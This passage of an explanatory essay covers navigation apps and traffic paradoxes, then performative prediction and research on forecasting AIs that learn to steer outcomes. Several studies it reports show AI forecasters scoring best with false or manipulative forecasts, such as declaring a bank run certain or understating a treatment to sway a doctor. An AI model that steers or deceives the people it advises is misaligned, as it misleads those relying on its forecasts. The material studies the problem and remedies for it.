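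Bittihn and Schadschneider also simulated individual cars that could move forward only when the space ahead was free. Some simulated drivers relied on their memory of past trips, and others on predictions like those from a navigation app, based on how many cars were on each road. The drivers made some choices at random and kept to their usual route if the expected saving was small. Both kinds of information could still produce the paradox.

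Real drivers seem to be further from the equilibrium than volunteers in a laboratory. Using GPS records from Minneapolis–St. Paul, Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, found that most people did not take the shortest path, so an app could change their routes. The harm depends on how many drivers already know the shortcut. If 2,000 of the 4,000 do, giving the app to everyone else raises the average from 67.5 minutes to 80, compared with a rise from 65 to 80 if no one knew it.

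### Crashes and other surprises

Navigation apps help people avoid unexpected delays, a major benefit that Braess's example leaves out. Every day in the example is the same, so drivers have only the shortcut to learn about.

Suppose instead that a crash sometimes doubles the time on the northern highway to 90 minutes. Drivers without an app don't hear about it in time and split evenly as usual, so their average trip takes 87.5 minutes. With the app, everyone takes the shortcut, and the trip takes 80 minutes. The app shortens the average trip by 7.5 minutes on days with a crash but lengthens it by 15 minutes on all other days, so it reduces average travel time overall only if there is a crash on more than two days in three.

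An app that showed the shortcut only after a crash would do better, with trips of 65 minutes on ordinary days and 80 on bad ones. According to Toso and colleagues, research on drivers who are uncertain about traffic conditions also finds that giving them full information is often not the best strategy, and that carefully limiting it can reduce congestion. But hiding a road works only until drivers find it themselves, and in this example anyone who does can save 25 minutes by using it.

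## What studies of navigation apps have found

Researchers have studied navigation apps by comparing two versions of one app on real roads, simulating traffic at different levels of app use, and asking volunteers to choose routes in a laboratory. The ideal test of whether the apps slow real traffic would compare a city full of app users with the same city without apps, but no company or government appears to have run it.

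### Google's experiment in ten cities

In the bridge example, an app could help by keeping most drivers off the shortcut. Google tested a much milder version of this idea in ten large US cities. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and the research team published it in the journal *Nature Cities*.

The researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments in each city and raised the penalty that the routing algorithm assigned to them. If a driver's usual recommendation used one of these segments and another route on similar roads took about as long, Google Maps now recommended the other route. This changed the recommendation for fewer than 2% of the trips they observed.

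For six months, each city switched between the new routing and the usual one from day to day, a design called a switchback experiment. Assigning the new routing to random drivers would have hidden part of its effect, because drivers in the comparison group would also have benefited from the emptier roads.

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5–1.0%. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. A 20-minute trip would therefore be about 24 seconds shorter if made entirely on targeted segments, and about 4 seconds shorter on typical affected segments.

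The gains were larger where the researchers targeted highways. In Los Angeles, speeds on the targeted roads rose by about 4.6%, according to an article by the news site SFGATE quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Michael Manville, an urban planning professor who had no part in the study, explains in the article that moving a few cars off a road can help noticeably if the road is on the verge of a long delay. This is because, under the fourth-power formula, the delay that traffic adds to a trip rises with the fourth power of the traffic, so 2% fewer cars would cut that delay by almost 8%, though total travel time would fall by a smaller percentage.

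Estimates of the environmental benefit differ. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of CO2 equivalent per city per year. SFGATE puts the savings at about 1,000 metric tons a year, roughly what 200 vehicles emit.

Google Maps still recommended its normal routes on the control days, so the experiment compared two kinds of app routing. The results show that normal routing can be improved, but not whether traffic would be better or worse if nobody had the app. Google was also studying its own product, although at least one author, Alexandre Bayen, works at the University of California, Berkeley.

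Speed is an imperfect measure of how drivers fared, because a diverted driver may go faster but travel farther and arrive no sooner. SFGATE reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, a smaller percentage than the rise in speed on the targeted roads.

Switching every day also can't reveal slow changes in behaviour. When a city adds road capacity, faster trips attract drivers whom the delays had put off. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes how this "induced traffic" brings the congestion back. Better routing could have the same effect. Bayen told SFGATE that the team kept its changes small because people who noticed faster roads would start driving more.

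A permanent version would also need drivers to cooperate. When van Essen and colleagues studied real route choices in 2020, compliance was 88% for advice to take the usual route but only 31% for advice to take a detour that would help other drivers. Google's detours took about as long as the usual routes, so drivers had less reason to refuse them. Google declined to tell SFGATE whether it had informed drivers or city authorities about the experiment.

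The earlier paper *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* simulated traffic in five cities under a central routing system that gave varying weight to the delay each driver causes others. A moderate weight was enough to reduce total travel time significantly, which suggests that larger gains are possible without every driver being selfless.

### Time saved by app users in Salt Lake City

Google has also estimated how much its ordinary routing helps. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated one day in December 2020 in Salt Lake City and found that users save 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions on average.

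The researchers reproduced the day's traffic from 7am to 7pm, using traffic counts from the city's sensors and the location histories of Google users who had agreed to share them. They then randomly picked as many vehicles as had requested directions from Google Maps and moved them to the route that was fastest when they set off. The other vehicles kept their original routes.

The vehicles that changed route saved 12.5% of their travel time, nearly twice the average for all the chosen vehicles, so only about half can have changed route. The rest were already on the best route. Some of their drivers may have been using an app that day, in which case the simulation understates how much apps help their users. It may also understate the benefit because the simulated app never changed a route during the trip.

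A more serious problem is that the savings were measured only for vehicles that received new routes. In the bridge example, when 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers have the app, their trips take 50 minutes instead of 65. A study that counted only those drivers would find a saving of 23%, even though everyone else's trip rose to 70 minutes and the average didn't change. Arora and colleagues don't report how travel times changed for the other drivers in Salt Lake City, so their study can't rule out a similar pattern there.

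The simulation was also only moderately accurate, with trip times that differed from real ones by about 17% off-peak and 25% at the evening peak. Such errors partly cancel when researchers compare two runs of the same simulation, but they still make a 6.5% saving less certain.

Traffic was light that day because of the pandemic, and Arora and colleagues expect bigger savings when roads are busier. Later simulations suggest this depends on how many drivers use an app.

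### What happens as more drivers follow an app

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using real recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. The study raised the share of drivers who follow an app from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and ran each step ten times with different randomly chosen drivers.

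To imitate people's imperfect knowledge, the simulation multiplied each road's expected travel time by a random number between 1 and 5, then sent the other drivers on the routes that were fastest by those altered times.

The researchers measured CO2 emissions and *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. Route diversity rose very slightly as drivers began following an app, but started to fall once somewhere between a quarter and half of them did. The table shows how much route diversity was lost at full adoption and how CO2 emissions per vehicle changed in heavy traffic. All figures are relative to a city where nobody follows an app.

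| City | Loss of route diversity at full adoption | CO2 emissions in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 4–7% | Google Maps and TomTom: 19–22% lower at full adoption. Mapbox and Bing Maps: about 12% lower at 60–70% adoption, 9% lower beyond that |
| Rome | 10–14% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service. At higher adoption, four of the six services raised emissions by 0.5–9% |

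In light traffic, more adoption nearly always meant lower emissions, except with three services in Rome.

Navigation apps reduce route diversity because they recommend similar routes for similar trips. Even competing services' routes overlapped by 76% on average, so a mixture of services led to much the same result. TomTom's eco-routing, which tries to save fuel on each trip, followed the same pattern because a route stops saving fuel when everyone takes it.

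To see why concentrating traffic does harm, Cornacchia and colleagues simulated a grid of identical streets. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as more drivers used the apps, even though the cars used fewer streets. When a second stream of cars crossed the first, the fastest routes met in the middle of the grid and emissions stopped falling. Similarly, the apps in Florence moved traffic to a main road with spare capacity, while in Rome they sent more cars to roads that were already busy.

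These results don't show how the apps would respond to jams caused by their simulated users, because the researchers requested routes for future dates and so received routes based on typical traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues expect continuous feedback between apps and drivers to make the concentration worse. But live data could also reduce it by directing later drivers away from an overloaded road, and the simulation can't show which would happen.

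The emissions figures also depend on how badly people choose routes without an app, because an app can improve more on bad choices. Cornacchia and colleagues varied the size of the random distortion and got consistent results, but they didn't check the distortion against the choices of real drivers without apps.

In a simulation of afternoon and evening traffic in Fremont, California, partial adoption also worked best. Some of the roughly 130,000 vehicles kept to familiar routes, while the others could change route on the way, as app users can. Delays were low when 30–60% of drivers could change route, but the network performed poorly when none could or when 90% or more could. Unlike the Italian simulations, this one updated its travel times every minute, so live information alone doesn't remove the problem.

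### A fast road that fills up

In the two-route model of Toso and colleagues, a queue can form for one road while the other still has room. They prove that traffic on the routes themselves settles at the same equilibrium from any starting state. That equilibrium depends on how many people are driving and how many of them follow the app.

In one numerical example, a short road can handle 900 cars an hour and a longer one can handle 1,800. Without an app, a third of drivers take the short road.

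If 1,500 cars arrive every hour, the average trip in the model takes 7.0 minutes when nobody has the app and 6.3 minutes when at least 30% of drivers have it and follow it exactly. The average trip is shortest when 27.5% of drivers do so, but a larger share adds less than a second.

If 2,100 cars arrive every hour, the short road is full once about 15% of drivers have the app. The app keeps recommending it because it is still faster than the long road for drivers who get onto it. When 42% or more of drivers follow the app, about 1,285 cars an hour head for the short road, which can admit only 900. The queue for it grows by about 385 cars every hour, while the long road has room for nearly 1,000 more.

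A real app would probably notice the queue and change its advice. In a more detailed simulation of individual cars, the short road filled up as the theory predicts, but the queue levelled off instead of growing without limit. That simulation covered only 15 minutes of traffic.

As the queue grew, total travel time on the two routes fell because fewer cars were getting onto them. Anyone who measured only those routes would have wrongly concluded that the app was reducing congestion.

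### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can take information away from every volunteer and measure the effect, which no field study has done. They also choose the formula that determines the volunteers' travel times, so they know exactly how much time the group could have saved.

Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, gave congestion information to all, some or none of their participants. Informing everyone made the outcome worse at first, but after participants adjusted, groups with some or all members informed did better than groups without the information. A developer who ended such a test early would have wrongly concluded that informing everyone does harm.

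Other experiments told people about travel conditions that changed from trip to trip. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), volunteers chose between two routes that became slower as more people used them. Telling them the conditions on each route before they set off increased their travel costs, as theory had suggested it could.

In another experiment, 12 groups of 12 people chose routes on a network designed so that accurate information during the trip would make the average trip slower. The information slowed the average trip in 11 of the 12 groups, although it also made the results less volatile.

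*Route vs. Segment* (Mak, Gisches and Rapoport, 2015) found that people who received information during the trip were more likely to stay with their previous route. People without it switched more often, but their switches cancelled out, and the overall pattern of route choices did not differ significantly between the two groups.

These results, together with the experiments on Braess's network that Bittihn and Schadschneider reviewed, confirm that the paradoxes can occur among real people and not just among the perfectly rational drivers of the theory. But they are weak evidence of how often the paradoxes occur on real roads, because researchers often choose a network where theory predicts one.

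People may also leave the choice of route to an AI agent, which can react differently to the same advice than a person would. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tested this with agents that repeatedly chose between two roads. After 30 rounds of plain numerical reports, the researchers switched to an advisory that pointed out the less crowded road but also contained a warning. In the next round, every agent took the other road, and the trip took 100 minutes.

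The agents recovered only slightly, and their trips averaged 91–96 minutes in the last 15 rounds. When the researchers made the opposite switch, from the advisory to plain numbers, nearly every agent rushed to the empty road at once. The swings then died down, and trips took 67–74 minutes. This shows that the wording of a forecast can matter as much as its accuracy. But the switch replaced the whole message, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the warning.

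### Apps that move people out of their cars

Researchers could learn more if an app suddenly failed or a city banned it, because all its users would lose it at once. The closest available evidence is about public transport and comes from a feature that reached some cities earlier than others.

In *Navigating Change*, Jerch, La Nauze and Peng (2026) studied 128 transit systems that got live vehicle tracking on Google Maps at different times. Three years after a system got the feature, its ridership per person was 14% higher. Commuter surveys showed that people were switching from cars, and there were signs that the air became cleaner. The effect was largest in the most complicated systems, where passengers have the most to gain from help.

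This design assumes that ridership would otherwise have followed similar trends in places that got the feature early and late. If that is true, the app reduced car traffic in a way that studies of drivers' routes would miss. The simulations described above would miss it too, because they all keep the number of car trips fixed.

### Who bears the traffic

Navigation apps move traffic from some streets to others. In 2017, to avoid jams on nearby highways, they sent so many drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. The City of Bellevue's *routes of health final report* describes the problem of apps sending drivers past schools and parks, which planners had placed away from main roads. In Los Angeles, traffic on one exit from the I-210 highway tripled between 2014 and 2017.

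Such cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because people complain when their street fills with traffic and hardly anyone reports a street that has become quieter. Traffic at the Los Angeles exit may also have grown for reasons other than apps. However, travel times on the highway and on nearby local routes became about equal, as they would if drivers were following apps.

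In the Italian simulations, traffic moved in the opposite direction, from small streets to highways and other major roads, which make up about 6% of the road network. As adoption rose from zero to 100%, these roads' share of CO2 emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that people who live beside such roads would face more noise and pollution.

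The two patterns probably differ because drivers without an app behave differently in each. The random distortion in the Italian simulations spreads those drivers over many small streets, so an app moves them onto the main roads. In Fremont, drivers without an app keep to the routes they know, while those with one leave the highway for local streets when it is jammed.

In Atlanta, Google's experiment shifted traffic from the central highway to many roads near the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh report that average speeds on these roads did not fall. This is good for drivers, but residents still have more cars going past, a harm that speed measurements don't capture.

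What a navigation app optimizes for also affects where traffic goes. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research on alternatives to the fastest route. Recommending safer routes moved traffic away from areas with many accidents or crimes, while recommending simpler routes, with few turns and junctions, put more traffic on highways.

### Why the findings conflict

None of these studies measured whether today's apps make the average trip in a real city shorter or longer. The field experiment is evidence only that an app can raise speeds slightly by steering a few drivers away from bottlenecks. The simulations suggest that ordinary app routing helps when traffic is light or few drivers use it, but in heavy traffic the gains often stop growing and sometimes turn into losses. Cornacchia and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies,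 which looked at different levels of traffic and adoption.

Studies can also disagree because they make different comparisons. Suppose all 4,000 drivers in the bridge example have the app and take the shortcut, and the company runs an experiment like Google's, sending 2% of them (80 drivers) back to the old routes. The average trip falls from 80 minutes to 79.3, so the experiment succeeds. A study that compared traffic with and without the app would instead find that the app had lengthened the average trip from 65 minutes to 80.

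## When training rewards a model for influencing outcomes

Navigation apps change traffic as a side effect of showing drivers fast routes. Some ways of training an AI advisor, however, reward the model for changing outcomes. This training favours models whose influence makes the world easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining treats the data as fixed, so it doesn't reward a model for changing them. Other methods try several forecasts or models, observe how well each one scores, and keep the best. These methods can reward a model for steering outcomes, because each score depends on outcomes that the forecast has influenced.

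Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate steering from learning by imagining that a new model θ replaces the current model φ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, and reducing it is steering.

### Why accuracy can favour a bad world

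Suppose depositors react so strongly to a public forecast that their bank fails 5% of the time when the forecast is 5%, 50% of the time when it is 50%, and 95% of the time when it is 95%. All three forecasts are then correct. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which comes to

- 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%,
- 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, and
- 0.0475 for a forecast of 95%.

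A system that chose the forecast with the lowest expected error would avoid 50%, because the outcome would then be as uncertain as a coin toss. But it would have no reason to choose 5% over 95%, although the bank would probably survive at 5% and almost certainly collapse at 95%.

Other common scores have the same defect. A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a score under which forecasters who can't affect the outcome do best only by reporting what they believe. Examples are squared error and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the log score to train language models on text. The forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that if such a rule treats the two outcomes alike, it gives correct forecasts better scores on average the closer they are to 0% or 100%.

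The post also shows that a scoring rule can favour one of the outcomes. For example, a developer could give the forecaster one point if the bank survives and subtract the squared error whether or not it does. The 5% forecast would then score 0.9025 on average and the 95% forecast 0.0025. The rule is still strictly proper, because forecasters who can't affect the outcome can't affect the bonus either. But the developer has to decide which outcome is better, and can't do that on the basis of accuracy alone.

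### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually false

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system that steers outcomes through its forecasts generally won't choose forecasts that come true. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from making it.

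Squared error shows why. Let R(p) be the chance of the event after a forecast of p, as in the election example. If the forecast rises slightly, the expected squared error changes at the rate

2(p − R(p)) + (1 − 2p)·R′(p),

where R′(p) is how much the true chance rises for each unit that the forecast rises. The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how much the forecast makes the outcome more or less predictable. A learner that takes the data as given responds only to the first part.

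At a fixed point, the first part is zero, but the second is nonzero unless the forecast is exactly 50% or has no influence at that point. Moving the forecast slightly in one direction therefore improves the score, as in the coin example, where the optimal forecast exaggerates.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run is

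R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true. The table compares them with two false forecasts.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast that a run is certain gets the best score. It is false, and it makes a run more likely than any of the true forecasts would.

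The forum post explains the incentive by comparing a forecaster to a trader. Suppose a trader owns 100 contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins, and the candidate has a 60% chance. The trader buys one more contract for 61 cents, and the purchase raises the candidate's chance to 60.5%. The new contract loses half a cent on average, but the other 100 gain half a cent each. The trader profits by paying more than the contract is worth, much as a forecaster can gain by overstating a probability.

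The size of the false statement depends on how much influence the forecast has. For squared error, setting the rate of change above to zero gives

p − R(p) = (p − ½)·R′(p),

so the best forecast can be wrong by at most half of R′. If raising the forecast by one percentage point never moves the true chance by more than 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities that resulted from it was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Because these worlds were invented, the result shows that large errors are possible but not how common they are in practice.

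### What a different score can repair

When there are only two outcomes, a developer can make the best forecast as accurate as desired. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast p. Its slope, g(p), measures how much the score rewards pushing the outcome one way, and the slope of g, written g′(p), measures how heavily the score penalizes inaccuracy. At the best forecast,

p − R(p) = R′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

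unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. The developer therefore needs a rule for which g is small compared with g′. An exponential function, g(p) = e^(Kp), makes the ratio 1/K everywhere. If R′ is never above 0.2, setting K to 20 keeps the error within one percentage point.

However, this score penalizes some errors far more than others. With K = 20, a one-percentage-point error lowers the forecaster's score about nine million times as much when the true chance is 90% as when it is 10%. A model trained on this score might learn very little about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that it grows exponentially as the developer demands more accuracy. The developer must also know a limit on R′ in advance.

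When there are three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For any rule the developer chooses, some pattern of influence makes the highest-scoring forecast wrong, and the error shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the influence.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, avoid this problem by scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. Suppose two similar borrowers get the same forecast p and default independently, each with probability q. Multiplying the two forecast errors gives (p − q)² on average. This average is zero whenever the forecast is correct, so the forecaster gains nothing by making defaults more predictable.

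The calculation needs at least two independent outcomes for the same forecast, which a developer can't get from a single bank run. It also leaves the forecaster indifferent between all correct forecasts, including 5% and 95% in the bank example.

### Incentives that appear by accident

Developers may reward influence without meaning to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what happens when a model can do better by changing its own future data. They call this incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and "revealed" if training leads the learner to act on it.

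In one of two small tests, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. The model fails the test if it increases its error now to reduce it later.

In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the training to count only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect.

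Models passed both tests under ordinary training. They often failed when the researchers added *population-based training* with large populations, even though the loss and rewards stayed the same. This method trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. More frequent replacement also increased failures.

Part of the reason is that selection can cover a longer period than each copy's own training. A copy that has made later rounds easier for itself scores better in them and is more likely to survive. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the selection step with a method that rewarded the total score over a chosen number of rounds. This method also produced cooperation, but only when it counted more than one round.

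Population-based training could fail even when selection took place every round, so there had to be another cause as well. It appeared in *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although the method counted only immediate rewards and involved no selection between copies. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so Q-learning can overestimate the value of cooperating.

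To fix this, the researchers tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, a different learner benefits. Context swapping reduced failures to near the level of ordinary training in both tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with some small populations and very frequent selection.

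Context swapping didn't work in the researchers' more realistic simulation of a news site. The site's model predicted which kind of article each visitor would click and placed that kind at the top. Seeing an article increased a visitor's interest in similar ones, and visitors who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the model accurate sooner, but also changed visitors' interests more and drove out most types of visitor faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type remained.

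Some of this drift was inevitable in the simulation under any training method. Selection increased the drift only among models with accuracy above 60% and slightly reduced it among weaker models. A developer who tested only a weak early version could therefore miss the problem.

Perhaps few developers use this exact training method, but many do something similar. If a company tests several versions of an advisor, each on its own group of real users, and keeps the most accurate one, it is also selecting partly for influence, provided the test runs long enough for the users to change.

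### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the reward for influence altogether. An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle produces a forecast.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the forecast from everyone. It waits for the outcome, scores the forecast automatically and trains the oracle on that score.
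3. Otherwise, people see the forecast, and the oracle gets no score for it.

A forecast is scored only when nobody has read it, so the model can't improve its score by influencing readers. It scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

The main objection to an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast is that people usually want to know what will happen after they see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as this kind of oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The oracle's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its public forecasts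 stayed wrong.

This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false once people act on them. For instance, a hospital may well want to know what a patient's risk would be if nobody responded to the prediction.

The design has practical drawbacks too. Some users get no answer, and the oracle learns only from those cases. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to give the treatment even when the forecast is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hidden forecasts occur only in the system's internal model of the world. Real users would no longer have to go without answers, but the answers would depend on that model being right.

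Hiding a forecast must also remove all of its influence on the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could then be predicting a world that the second has influenced. A navigation app would face this problem constantly, because if it hid a forecast from one driver while thousands of others saw nearly the same one, the app would still influence the outcome.

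### Ignoring the model's own influence

A less drastic remedy keeps forecasts public but calculates each training update as if the outcome had been fixed in advance. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, because it stops the calculation from including the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the formula for squared error, it removes the second part and leaves 2(p − R(p)). Training then lowers forecasts that are too high and raises those that are too low.

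Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that training with stop-gradients can converge only to forecasts that come true. They see this as beneficial because people get accurate information and the training does not optimize for the most predictable world.

Training doesn't select for good outcomes either. In the newspaper's bank example, small updates move the forecast to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on where training happened to start. For this reason, Treutlein and Hudson consider it safest to ask an oracle only about things its answers can't affect.

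The remedy is also easy to undo by accident. A common form of reinforcement learning tries random variations of a forecast and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Because those forecasts affected the outcomes, this again rewards the model for its influence. Choosing the training settings that give the best total score over a period of use has the same effect.

Even a model that was never rewarded for influencing outcomes in training might steer them later. Hudson (2024) suggests in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected score. This is harmless on historical data, since no forecast can change the past. But once people act on the forecasts, the model would favour forecasts that make the outcome predictable. This is a hypothesis about how training might generalize, and removing part of the training update wouldn't rule it out.

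### Making forecasters compete

When a forecast affects the outcome only through a single decision, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each possible choice. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always keeps cases low. No single forecast can be right, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

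This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. It also creates a new way to manipulate that decision. Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, retold here with a doctor and squared error. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, so the false figure is never tested, and the expected error falls to 0.1875.

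Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. With two, raising one forecaster's score lowers the other's. Steering the doctor toward a treatment with a more predictable outcome makes the task easier for both, so neither gets a higher score from it.

Suppose the doctor believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment. If one forecaster says A cures 20%, the other can honestly say 50%. The doctor then chooses A, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.3² = 0.09 on average. If one forecaster claims B cures 60%, the doctor chooses B, and an honest rival wins by 0.35² = 0.1225. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium the doctor chooses the best treatment and both forecasters describe it honestly. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this.

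Forecasts for the treatments the doctor doesn't choose can still be somewhat wrong. To make those forecasts honest too, the doctor would sometimes have to choose at random, but only among acceptable treatments.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training gave full credit for influencing the user's choice. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions users took but less accurate across all eight actions, and users' results soon stopped improving. Adding competition raised both kinds of accuracy and improved users' results. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and it worked faster than taking away the credit for influence.

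The method requires at least two forecasts for every option, and the options have to be specific. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but not which dish, so a forecast could still influence the choice of dish.

The method requires that forecasts influence the outcome only through one decision-maker's choice, which is a more serious limitation for an advisor with many users. Depositors in a bank run each decide for themselves, so no single choice accounts for all of the forecast's effect on the outcome. The proofs also assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Hudson's simulation suggests that small disagreements do no harm, but it doesn't cover forecasters with very different information.

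### Would a language model steer?

In October 2019, Abram Demski posted *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about an imaginary prediction system, on the forum LessWrong. Readers argued over whether such a system would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a system whose model of the world doesn't represent any part of that world as the system itself. The model might include a Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, but not the fact that the system is that Predict-O-Matic. On this view, the system wouldn't choose forecasts for their effects. Critics replied that it could still produce self-fulfilling prophecies by working out what this apparently reliable predictor would output and then outputting the same thing.

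Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning result supports the critics on one point. The agent stored only an estimated value for each of two actions and had no representation of itself, yet it often learned the behaviour that improved its own future. However, it was acting on a simple correlation, which is far from planning to influence readers.

A language model can't change the existing text it learns to predict during pretraining, so this stage doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes. Reinforcement learning could reward influence if developers scored the model's forecasts after people had acted on them. Training on user approval could also reward influence.

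*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a direct test. The tester tells a language model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. In a second version, the tester says people will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments in the first version, it may be favouring predictions that are easy to make true.

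Such a result would still need careful interpretation, because a model might suggest simple experiments only because they are good advice for people who will follow it. A tester could check this by also asking the model for the most useful experiment, without asking it to predict anything. The experiments by Krueger, Armstrong, Hudson and their colleagues can't replace this kind of test, because they all used small models in artificial environments.

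## Choosing an objective that counts the effects on people

A model still influences people even when it isn't rewarded for doing so, so its designer has to decide how it should account for those effects. One option is to have the model predict the result of each possible action and leave the choice to someone else. Another is to train it on an objective that includes its effects on people. Both require data that ordinary records rarely contain.

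### Predicting the result of each action

In the radiotherapy example, the hospital used predicted survival to choose whom to treat, but it needed to know how much radiotherapy would improve each patient's survival. A second model could predict each patient's survival both with and without radiotherapy.

| Tumour | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
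| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

Doctors can then apply a separate rule, such as treating only patients who gain at least 10 points, because a smaller gain isn't worth the side effects. This rule selects the patients with fast-growing tumours. Of 1,000 patients, 475 survive, compared with 400 when the hospital treated only the slow-growing tumours. If the side effects later become milder, the doctors can change the rule without changing the model.

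The hospital can't fill in this table from its records. At first it treated everyone, so no record shows how untreated patients fared. Later it treated every slow-growing tumour and no fast-growing one, so neither group contained both treated and untreated patients. Comparing the fast-growing tumours before and after the change would help, but anything else that changed in the meantime would distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore warn against building a model on past records without considering who received treatment at the time.

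Assigning treatments at random gives the most reliable data. Without random assignment, the developer has to find similar patients who received different treatments for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The developer can't easily be sure of this, since doctors may have chosen to treat the patients who looked stronger without recording that reason.

Separate predictions work best when there are few possible actions and one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. A navigation app can't predict how long a road will take one driver without knowing how many others will get the same advice.

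### One model for several objectives

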